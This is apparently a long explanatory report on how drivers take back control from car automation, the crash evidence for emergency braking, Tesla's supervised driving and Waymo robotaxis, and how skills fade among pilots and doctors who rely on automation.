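If a car is 40 metres behind another and gaining on it at 10 metres a second, its time to collision is 4 seconds. That time will start to rise only when the driver's braking, b, exceeds 100 ÷ 40, or 2.5 metres per second squared. A driver who brakes at a steady 2 metres per second squared will stop gaining after five seconds, with 15 metres to spare. Yet her time to collision will dip slightly for the first second or so, which would place her among the 78.5%. A driver can therefore have a lower margin after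 a takeover and still be driving well.

The more worrying cases are in a separate set of 749 that Wang and Zhou reviewed because of small margins, violent movements or strong reactions. In 323 of these, the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle in its path. In 40% of those 323 cases, time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover, which left little time for a second attempt. In 97 of the 323, the vehicle visible on the video was missing from the car's recorded data, appeared there late or didn't match it. Wang and Zhou couldn't determine which part of the car was at fault, or how common such cases are in ordinary driving.

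### What prompts a driver to step in

Wang and Zhou also tried to explain when drivers take over. They used looming, the closing speed divided by the gap, which rises as the vehicle ahead appears to expand more quickly in the driver's view. They fitted a formula for how people brake to data from 822 takeovers. They assumed that, at a given speed and gap, twice the looming leads to twice the braking.

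They then used the formula to compare what the automation did in the seconds before a takeover with what a person would probably have done. Suppose the car is 60 metres behind another and closing at 3 metres a second. If the automation does nothing for a second, looming rises to 0.053. A person might have eased off and reduced the closing speed to 2.5 metres a second, which would put looming at 0.044. The difference is about 0.01, and each additional 0.01 went with about 20% higher odds that the system would switch off in the next quarter of a second.

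This suggests that drivers compare the car's braking with their own, and step in when it brakes later than they would. But the measure improved the researchers' predictions only slightly, and a model without any theory of human braking could predict much of the same behavior. Drivers also have to be looking at the road to make this comparison.

The study has other limits. Much of the data comes from volunteers who installed the software and uploaded their drives, and they are probably more enthusiastic and better informed than most owners. Some contributed far more clips than others. When reviewers relabelled 325 clips without seeing the first labels, they agreed on 79.4%, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. The video shows the road but not the driver, so nobody can tell who was watching and who had just looked up. The study also can't show what would have happened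 if the automation had stayed on.

### What makes a takeover better or worse

Heavy traffic makes takeovers harder. Liang and colleagues tested 57 people in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The simulated car drove itself on a two-lane motorway at 100 kilometres an hour. When a crash ahead was seven seconds away, the car beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!" The driver had to move into the left lane, pass the crash and move back. Each person did this nine times, with zero, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre and three levels of a memory task.

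Seven seconds was enough for every driver to avoid a crash, though many would have liked longer. In denser traffic, drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision, and they felt less satisfied and more at risk. The memory task also reduced the time to collision, but it had no clear effect on braking or steering.

The Delft and Villanova experiments distracted drivers with a conversation or a memory task, which leaves out much of what makes a phone distracting. Their results therefore don't show that distraction hardly matters. A phone occupies the driver's eyes and at least one hand, and the driver often wants to know how a message will end. Azimi and colleagues cite earlier research in which visual tasks such as reading led to slower and less stable takeovers than listening did. A good test would let people use their own phones for as long as they liked before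 the request to take over.

Drivers also get tired over time. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues describe, tired drivers given five seconds to take over braked harder, chose worse paths and were at greater risk of crashing than alert drivers. Most experiments are too short to detect this effect. The Delft requests came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation took over, when a real driver would barely have started reading.

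### Better alerts

Purely visual requests to take back control do badly, probably because a driver who is reading won't notice a light on the dashboard. *Buzz Buzz*, a doctoral thesis from Rice University (Pandey, 2021), reviews experiments that compared pictures, sounds and vibration. In one experiment, a request that used all three worked best and a visual request alone worked worst. Warnings that use more senses also seem more urgent and more annoying, which is fine in an emergency but tiresome at every motorway exit.

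Pandey used vibration to tell people about the road before they had to do anything. His participants played the phone game Fruit Ninja in a simulator while the car drove itself, and some felt vibration patterns that stood for different traffic situations. Those who felt the patterns answered more questions about the traffic correctly and seemed to play just as well, but they looked up less often. That could be a weakness in a real car, since a person who relies on the vibrations won't see a hazard that the car has missed. The experiment did not test whether the vibrations helped participants take over.

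A takeover request can come too late to help. *Research on Takeover Safety* describes tests of two real cars in situations that made them leave their lane. On average, one car alerted the driver to take over 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 16 and 14 metres in those times, but 79 metres in the time an average driver takes to react. A driver who waited for the request would still be looking up when the car left the lane.

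### How much warning to give

Researchers still disagree about how much warning drivers should get. *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers’ Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance* contrasts studies of five or six seconds with others of seven or eight, and uses seven in its own experiment. The choice of seven seconds is partly convention, since many researchers have copied it from an early study.

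A request to take back control can come too early, because a driver who can't yet see any reason for it may take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were happiest with seven seconds of warning, but paid more attention to whatever else they were doing when they had nine.

A two-stage warning may avoid this problem. The driver gets one alert to prepare and a later one to take control, which gives her time in between to finish her sentence, put down the laptop and look around. This works only for events known in advance, such as mapped roadworks.

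Liang and colleagues propose that the car should instead adapt the warning to the driver. It would predict how long she needs to respond and add a buffer, the time left to deal with the hazard after she responds. The buffer would be 6.35 seconds if she is likely to respond within three seconds, and 5.30 seconds otherwise. In the Delft experiment, drivers with buffers of five to six seconds drove most smoothly and felt safest.

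That result is weaker than it looks. Everyone had seven seconds in total, so the people with a buffer of five to six seconds were those who responded within one or two. They may have driven well because they were quick, in which case a longer warning wouldn't make slower drivers drive as well.

The proposed rule can also give less time to a driver who is likely to need more. A driver likely to need 2.9 seconds would get 9.25 in total, while one likely to need 3.1 would get only 8.4. The researchers found that their rule came about 13% closer to the times drivers said they wanted than a fixed seven seconds did. But most drivers wanted more than seven seconds, so a fixed nine might have done about as well.

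Adjusting the warning time to each driver is still sensible, because it gives the slowest drivers the most time. No driver has yet tried a car that does this, and it depends on predicting who will be slow before the request goes out. Even if the prediction is right, a driver will sometimes need twelve seconds when only six are available.

### When the driver doesn't know who is driving

All of this assumes that the driver knows whether she or the car is in control, but in many cars drivers can easily get this wrong, a problem called mode confusion. Wang and Zhou explain that braking commonly switches speed control off, while pressing the accelerator may switch it off or only override it, depending on the make, so they left the accelerator out of their timing measure. A button can also end the automation without any pedal movement.

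Suppose a driver taps the brake because the car ahead has slowed, then relaxes, thinking the automation is still steering. If the automation has switched off completely and her car is drifting, she may have about three seconds before it leaves the lane.

This question can be confusing even after a crash, as a fatal one in Katy, Texas, shows. On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 was driving along a residential street with a 30 mph speed limit. The street ends at a junction where drivers have to turn right. The car went straight on at more than 70 mph and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman who was standing in the front room.

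Three days later, *Tesla allegedly in driver-assist mode crashes into house, woman killed* (Hemingway and Pereira, 2026) reported the sheriff's statement that the driver had been using "an automated driving assistance system". The driver had told the police that the self-driving software was on, according to *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (Condon, 2026). But in The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*, the victim's family say he told officers he had engaged Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system for steering, accelerating and braking within a lane.

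NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, states that, according to the car's data, the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. So he was right that he had switched the system on, and Tesla was right that he had overridden it. Knowing that such a system was on doesn't settle who was controlling the speed.

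The report does not explain why he pressed the pedal. He may have mistaken it for the brake, fallen ill or misunderstood what the car was doing. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so the crash does not prove that he was confused. It does show that a person can take control of a car's speed in a moment, with one foot and without the understanding that a safe takeover needs.

Level 3 rules are meant to prevent such ambiguity by requiring the car to hand back the whole task at once. Level 2 cars allow many partial handovers, in which the driver brakes, accelerates or steers for a moment and the system switches off, waits or carries on. A clear display can show her which has happened, but she has to look at it just when she should be looking at the road. A distinct sound or a change in the feel of the wheel might work better, if every make used the same signal.

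## Does relieving attention make the roads safer?

Looking away from the road and taking over slowly matter mainly because they may lead to crashes. The amount of crash data varies widely among the four designs. The data cover hundreds of thousands of crashes for emergency braking and hundreds of millions of miles for driverless taxis, but there is hardly any data for cars that let the driver look away until alerted to take over.

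### Emergency braking

Researchers seldom know how far people have driven each car, so they use crashes that a system can't prevent as a stand-in for distance. Suppose cars without emergency braking hit the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind. If cars with emergency braking hit the vehicle ahead 50 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, the system appears to have halved the crashes in which a car hits the vehicle ahead.

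*Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (PARTS, 2025) applies this method to 98 million vehicles from nine carmakers, using police reports from 16 states. PARTS is a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and NHTSA.

| Crashes in which a car hits the one ahead | Reduction with emergency braking | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% |
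| Moderate injury or worse | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% |
| Serious injury or death | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% |

PARTS suggests that high speeds and impaired drivers may explain the weaker result for the worst crashes. The role of speed fits the earlier braking arithmetic, in which the gap a car needs grows with the square of the closing speed. Newer systems do somewhat better, reducing all such crashes by 51.6% in cars from 2021 to 2023, compared with 45.5% in cars from 2015 to 2017.

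The results for pedestrians are less consistent. PARTS found only 8.5% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI, 2026) found 35% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 57% fewer in which a car hit the one ahead. UMTRI studied about 12 million General Motors vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024, whereas PARTS pooled many makers' systems, some much older. GM supplied the equipment records and is a partner in the project, though UMTRI estimated the effects independently. UMTRI's higher figures may show what a good recent system can do, but they don't represent the average car.

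Waymo estimates that these crashes make up about a quarter of the total, so halving them would prevent roughly one in eight of all crashes.

### Partial automation

In 2024, IIHS and its partner, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), reported on BMW and Nissan cars from the 2010s. HLDI had found that Nissan Rogues with emergency braking and collision warnings had 8% fewer insurance claims for damage to other vehicles. Adding ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, brought no further improvement. But insurance claims don't show the type of road, so thousands of minor collisions in town could have hidden a real benefit on motorways.

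Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore used police reports from 17 states in *Convenience or safety system?* (2024), which at first seemed to find the missing benefit. Rogues with emergency braking hit the vehicle ahead 49% less often than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, and those with ProPILOT Assist did so 62% less often. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist and lane departure prevention also had 44% fewer lane-departure crashes.

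She then compared fast roads with slow ones. Drivers mostly use ProPILOT Assist on motorways, and below 37 miles an hour its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. If the system were preventing the crashes, the advantage should have been smaller on slow roads. It was about the same on both, so something else about these cars or their owners probably explained it.

Better headlights may explain some of the differences, which were largest in the dark, because the Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have them. But better headlights cut single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15%, so they can't account for the whole 44%. The owners may also have been more careful drivers. David Harkey of IIHS concluded that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

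The closest newer evidence comes from PARTS, which compared cars that only nudge a drifting driver back into the lane with cars that can also steer continuously. The first group had 5.3% fewer single-vehicle crashes in which the car left the road, and the second had 4.4% fewer. For crashes with moderate injuries or worse, the reductions were 9.2% and 10.6%. The intervals overlap widely, so continuous steering seems to add little.

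The PARTS data covered only the equipment each car left the factory with, and not all the cars with lane centring had a full Level 2 system. Drivers also leave lane systems switched off more often than emergency braking, which would hide some of any benefit or harm. So far, the independent studies show neither the safety gain that carmakers claim nor the extra crashes that research on vigilance might lead us to expect.

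### Tesla's comparison with the average driver

Tesla claims a much larger benefit. It gives a figure of one major collision per 6 million miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised). When The Next Web reported the figure, it was 5.3 million miles, about eight times the 660,000 miles for the average US driver. Crash definitions, car age and road type all affect this comparison.

Tesla calculated the US average by dividing the miles driven by all vehicles by the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. The major collisions it counts for its own cars are mostly those severe enough to set off airbags or similar restraints. A car with a broken wheel may need a tow even if no airbag went off, so the US average probably includes some milder crashes. But the federal figures leave out crashes not reported to the police. Tesla acknowledges that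 such differences could raise or lower the average.

The average vehicle on North American roads is 12.6 years old, according to Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of safety studies the company compiled for European regulators. Many cars that old lack emergency braking. Tesla found that its supervised system had 71% to 90% fewer major collisions than older Teslas with no active safety features, and 40% to 69% fewer than manually driven Teslas with those features.

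Highways have fewer crashes per mile than streets. In 2025, North American Tesla owners drove 63% of their Full Self-Driving miles on highways, compared with 46% of their manual miles in cars with active safety. If a car had one crash per 4 million miles on highways and one per million elsewhere, however it was driven, raising its share of highway miles from 46% to 63% would cut its crash rate by about 20% without any improvement in the driving.

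Tesla's European studies avoid this problem by comparing collision rates on the same type of road. Major collisions were 69% less frequent on main roads, 50% less frequent on busy urban streets and 40% less frequent on local streets. These reductions correspond to 1.7 to 3.2 times the distance per collision, which is still a large claim but far less than eight times.

The company admits it couldn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. If owners switch the system off in snow or roadworks, their hardest miles count as manual driving. Tesla's European data have the same weakness. According to EVWire (2026), Tesla reported no collisions in 41.9 million kilometres of supervised motorway driving between April and July, and 88 in 429.3 million kilometres of manual driving. At the manual rate, there would have been eight or nine collisions in the supervised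 driving. Luck alone would produce zero about once in 5,000 such periods, so the difference is probably real, but easier conditions or more careful drivers could explain some of it.

Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, dismissed an earlier claim of "7x fewer" collisions as marketing and thought the data showed nothing useful. The later figures by road type are more informative, but outsiders still can't check them properly. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, had to work from redacted federal records. Even an accurate figure would reflect the combined safety of the software and an attentive driver.

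### Conditional automation

There are too few Level 3 cars to calculate a useful crash rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls them "very rare", and the German systems worked mostly in slow motorway traffic before their makers withdrew them.

Suppose 10,000 such cars each covered 600 miles a year with the system on, for a total of 6 million miles. Human drivers on city streets have roughly one serious-injury crash per 5 million miles, so at that rate these cars would have about one a year. A traffic jam on a motorway is probably safer than a city street, so the real number would be lower, and researchers would wait many years for a result.

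They would also have to decide how to count a crash that happens just after a takeover request. If a driver looks up from a film, takes the wheel and hits a lorry three seconds later, a person was driving at the time, but leaving the crash out of the system's record would hide the risk that Level 3 introduces.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, compared with its estimate of 0.21 for average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from Waymo's published rates and differences, apart from rounding.

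| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Observed with Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag firing in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |

Chance could easily have made the count of serious crashes one or six instead of three. If we treat the human figure as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction in serious crashes runs from about 85% to 99%. Waymo's previous update, Waymo (2026), covered 220 million miles to the end of March and also implies three serious crashes, so the latest 50 million miles apparently added none, when human drivers would have had about eight. Late reports could still raise the count, because Waymo needs a police report to confirm a serious injury and marks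 a case "unknown" until it gets one.

The human benchmark largely determines these results. Waymo builds it in four steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and miles travelled for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways.
2. It counts vehicles in crashes, because it counts its own cars that way. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that also crashed once in 100 miles would look twice as dangerous if Waymo compared it with the first figure.
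3. It gives more weight to the parts of a city where its taxis drive most, which tend to be dense areas where people also crash more.
4. For crashes with any injury, it assumes that people don't report 32% of them to the police, which raises the human rate by almost half.

Without the fourth step, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags.

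The exclusion of freeways is more important. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison, so its record can't show how safely its cars drive at high speed. The cities where it operates also get almost no snow.

A crash also doesn't count if nothing touches the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a Waymo that took a freeway by mistake in October 2025 and stopped in the right lane, where there was no shoulder. More than two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Police data also leave out human-driven cars that weren't touched, so the rule is fair in principle. But if robotaxis stop in strange places more often than human drivers do, the rule will leave out more of the harm robotaxis cause than of the harm human drivers cause.

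### Independent checks and objections

Waymo's own staff built the benchmark and chose the outcomes. The methods have passed peer review at journals, and anyone can download the crash list and mileage, which is more than other robotaxi companies offer. Critics cited by Quartz (2026) still want more independent evaluations and point out that the cars drive only on mapped urban roads and that the data include few severe crashes.

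Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made one such evaluation for IIHS in *Rise of the machines*. They read companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such incidents in about 50 million driverless miles. That rate was 68% below the human rate, which implies that human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance. For injury crashes, the rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

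The results vary by city. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures measure different outcomes, and Waymo adjusts for its use of busier streets, but the gap between them shows how much the answer depends on what researchers count.

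The 68% may also be too low. Drivers fail to report many crashes that they should, while the researchers counted nearly every Waymo crash that met the standard. That count depends on their judgement of written accounts, though, and they warn that reading each one by hand won't work as the number of robotaxis grows.

Another objection is that the average driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, half asleep or driving old cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested the effect of older cars over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer equipment explains little of the difference. There is no similar figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how far they drive.

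Much of the remaining danger in Waymo crashes seems to come from inattentive people in other cars, and Waymo can't remove it by improving its own driving. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers do, while other vehicles hit them from behind only 40% less often. Understanding AI reviewed 78 recent crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, and most of Waymo's own apparent mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. The review relied on Waymo's descriptions, which may favour the company.

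### How many miles would a claim about deaths need?

Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to judge deaths separately. According to PARTS, 40,901 people died on US roads in 2023, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. That is roughly one death per 78 million miles, so average driving would result in three or four deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

If a fleet had the average rate of one death per 78 million miles, it would have a 5% chance of driving about 234 million miles without a death. A fleet would therefore have to drive about that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is safer than average, and each death would increase the distance needed.

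| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below the average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 234 million |
| 1 | 371 million |
| 2 | 493 million |
| 3 | 607 million |

The first row of the table doesn't apply to Waymo. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, was thrown into the path of another vehicle and died. The table counts such deaths regardless of who was at fault, as Waymo's own comparisons do.

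Detecting smaller improvements takes far more driving. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 20% reduction in deaths, a fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take more than 50 years at the 4 million miles a week that Waymo was driving in June. All these distances are rough because they are based on the national average, which includes freeways and country roads. A proper test would compare the taxis with the rate of fatal crashes on the streets where they drive.

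The fall in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, but deaths may not fall by the same proportion. Emergency braking, for example, was less effective in the worst crashes. Waymo has simulated fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but Waymo designed the test, and simulated drivers may not behave like real ones.

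### Other robotaxis

No other American operator publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox from 2021 to 2024, but couldn't tell whether those counts were high or low for the distance driven.

Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had driven about 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, according to an estimate used by Fortune (2026). They had 14 crashes, or one every 57,000 miles, which is four times the rate of minor collisions that Tesla gives for average drivers. This comparison may be somewhat unfair to Tesla. IIHS says that robotaxi companies are more likely than ordinary drivers to report every crash that qualifies, and that a minor bump can qualify because it damages expensive sensors. IIHS judged only 22% of the crashes in its sample serious enough for a police report. If the same share applied to Tesla, about three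 of its 14 crashes would be that serious, or one every 260,000 miles. That is close to the national rate for each vehicle of about one police-reported crash per 300,000 miles. But the IIHS sample ended in 2024, when companies still had to report trivial scrapes. A 2025 amendment brought the damage thresholds closer to those for human drivers, so a larger share of Tesla's 14 crashes would probably be serious enough for a police report, and its rate would then be worse than the national one. There are too few crashes to settle this, and Tesla redacts the descriptions that would help.

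China's Apollo Go claims over 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove people's posts about robotaxi problems.

### A lower crash rate and more travel

Total harm is the crash rate multiplied by the distance travelled. If the crash rate falls by 80%, travel would have to rise by 400%, to five times its old level, to cancel out the gain. Waymo mistakenly says that a rise of more than 80% would be enough, which makes its own case look weaker. If travel rose by 80%, harm would still fall by 64%, because 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36.

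That calculation assumes every trip switches to a driverless car. Suppose instead that only 10 of every 100 miles switch, and that those passengers then travel 80% more. The other 90 miles keep the old risk per mile and the 18 driverless miles have a fifth of it, so total harm falls by 6.4%. If the passengers used to walk or take the train, all 18 miles would be added to the original 100, and road harm would rise by 3.6%.

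People might well travel more. In a 2018 experiment, Mustapha Harb and colleagues gave 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area a free chauffeur for a week, to imitate owning a self-driving car. Their vehicle travel rose by 83%, partly because they sent the chauffeur on errands without them. The sample was very small and the service was free and new, so the long-term increase could be much smaller. Waymo cites other studies in which shared driverless cars reduce total travel, but this presumably requires people to share rides or give up their own cars.

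The number of crashes a technology prevents also depends on how widely it is used. Waymo's cars drive 4 million miles a week, less than one in 10,000 of the miles Americans drive. A Waymo is much safer per mile than an ordinary car with emergency braking, but emergency braking almost certainly prevents far more crashes in total because it is in most new cars.

### When a whole fleet makes the same mistake

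Human drivers mostly have their lapses at different times. If each of 10,000 drivers has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a dangerous lapse on any day, there will be about ten lapses a day, and very rarely more than 25. Now suppose 10,000 robotaxis share a software fault that affects all of them on one day in 1,000. The average is still ten failures a day, but all 10,000 happen on the same day, and no city has enough ambulances or tow trucks for that.

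In early April 2026, Apollo Go's service in Wuhan appeared to shut down suddenly, according to Understanding AI. Its taxis stopped across the city, including on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. A power cut in San Francisco had a similar effect on Waymo, although the trigger came from outside the cars.

The possibility of a shared fault also makes crash statistics less reassuring. The usual confidence intervals treat crashes as independent events, so they don't account for a rare fault that affects every car at once. Waymo's record combines many software versions, and a new version could introduce a fault that didn't show up in earlier miles. Shared software does let engineers correct a mistake in every car with one update, whereas each new human driver has to learn separately not to text. But an update can fail, and Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after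 the company said it had fixed the problem.

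## Skill and checking in cockpits, clinics and software

Crash rates don't show whether people drive worse after years of letting a car do the driving. Pilots, doctors and programmers have also handed much of their work to machines while remaining responsible for the result. Researchers have tested some of them with the machine switched off.

### Why unused skills fade

Bainbridge doubted that operators could keep watch over a reliable machine, and she thought that years of watching would make them worse at taking over. Experienced operators move an industrial plant to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and correct back and forth. Judging the size and timing of each adjustment takes regular practice, so experts who have only monitored for years may handle the controls like beginners. When a fault forces them to take over, they may be unable to tell whether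 the plant is behaving oddly because of the fault or their own clumsy corrections.

The operator's knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching can't replace. She usually takes over from the machine because something has gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual even though hers has faded.

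Bainbridge pointed out that the people monitoring automated plants in her day had once run them by hand and still relied on what they had learned then. Later operators would not have that experience. Similarly, most owners of partially automated cars presumably learned to drive without automation, but people who learn with it on may never acquire the skills to be a useful backup.

Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training. Operators who have to step in only once in five years get almost none of the practice that daily alarms would give them, so the plant's owner has to pay to train them for something that hardly ever happens.

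### What airline pilots retained

In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and work the controls, but had become much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of where they were. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked whether automation has a similar effect on pilots who never stop flying.

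In a NASA simulator, researchers took away the automation in stages from 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Only two of the 16 ever practised with all the automation off. The group's manual flying skills held up fairly well. During the descent, the pilots missed one of 48 assigned altitudes with the autopilot on and five of 48 when flying by hand, a difference that chance could explain. They did worse when they had to break off a landing and climb away, which is a busy few minutes. In one of the two hand-flying conditions, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions.

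Navigating without the flight computer went much worse, and only one pilot avoided a significant error. Seven misjudged where they should have abandoned the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Nearly all could still work the old radio equipment, but they had trouble checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what to do next, tasks the computer normally did for them.

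The researchers also disabled the system that alerts pilots to faulty instruments, then introduced three faults. In the hardest test, they blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. All 16 pilots noticed a problem and 15 eventually diagnosed it. But 15 also let the aircraft get close to a stall, and half of them set off the stall warning four to 13 times. Pilots who said they had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better than the others.

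About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their mental skills if they follow what the automation is doing. The results might also arise because people whose minds wander easily navigate badly even with constant practice. The researchers had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so they couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost. They had also told the co-pilot to follow orders and offer no advice, so a real crew might have done better.

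### Air France 447

The fault that gave those pilots the most trouble had already contributed to the crash of an airliner. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud. The captain was resting and two co-pilots were in charge. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot switched off.

BEA's *Final Report* (2012), by the French air accident investigator, reconstructs what followed.

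| Time since the autopilot switched off | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The co-pilot in the right seat takes the controls and soon raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speed readings |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left-hand display becomes correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns |
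| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and a pilot recovers by lowering the nose. The co-pilot instead kept raising it for most of the first minute and a half. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute by the time the captain came back. It crashed, killing all 228 people on board.

The crew had poor information. They got no message that the airspeed readings disagreed, and a guidance display that vanished and reappeared may have encouraged the co-pilot to raise the nose. The stall warning was worse, because it stopped while the aircraft was still deep in the stall. The computers treated their measurements as invalid when the indicated speed fell below 60 knots. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, which made the right action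 seem like a mistake. Neither co-pilot mentioned the warning. BEA found that other crews who lost their airspeed readings had also tended to disbelieve the stall warning.

Forgotten skill only partly explains the accident. Neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude, or to handle unreliable airspeed there, so they couldn't have lost those skills through disuse. Both had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but with different symptoms and without the many messages they faced that night. Automation probably contributed to this gap in their training, because an autopilot that nearly always flies the cruise makes practice there look unnecessary. In six months the co-pilot at the controls had flown 368 hours but made only 18 take-offs and 16 landings, the parts of a flight that pilots most often fly by hand.

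### What a cockpit has that a car lacks

Airlines select their pilots and keep testing them. The captain of Air France 447 had eight training sessions and checks between March 2008 and April 2009, while most drivers pass one test and never take another. American rules also stop pilots from flying on instruments after six months without practice, whereas a driver can join a motorway after ten years without driving.

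An airliner also has a second pilot. On Air France 447, the other co-pilot noticed the climb within about half a minute and told his colleague several times to descend. The advice was right, but he didn't say what height or nose angle to aim for, and he soon went back to looking for the fault. A driver who misreads a situation usually has nobody beside her watching the instruments.

Pilots also usually have more time than drivers. In the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, a car travelling at 65 miles an hour would cover about 1.3 kilometres, with many obstacles along the way. If two professional pilots could lose control in under a minute with no obstacles nearby, ten seconds looks short for a driver who has been reading.

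But drivers have some advantages over pilots. A driver can see the road and can often make a bad situation safer by braking, whereas a pilot can't stop in the air. Most owners of partial automation also steer by hand for part of nearly every trip, so their basic car control is unlikely to fade much. If the pilots' results carry over, drivers are more likely to lose the habit of thinking ahead, such as noticing early that a lane is about to close. The experiments with pilots don't show how large that loss would be.

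### Colonoscopy with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor draws a camera out through the patient's bowel and looks for polyps, small growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the same picture and draws a box around anything suspicious. The doctor still has to look, like a driver supervising a self-driving car.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without such software, before and after it was introduced at four Polish centres. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that may become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months after, the figure was 22.4% of 648 procedures. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding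 an adenoma were still 31% lower.

The review found no other direct evidence that AI had reduced doctors' skills. It also notes that the Polish researchers did not assign procedures at random, so the season, a longer-term trend or a change in the patients could explain the result. A change in the patients seems quite possible, because once the software was in use, some patients were examined with it and others without. If doctors tended to use it on patients who seemed likely to have polyps, they would have found fewer polyps in the other patients even if their skill had stayed the same.

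Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
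|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

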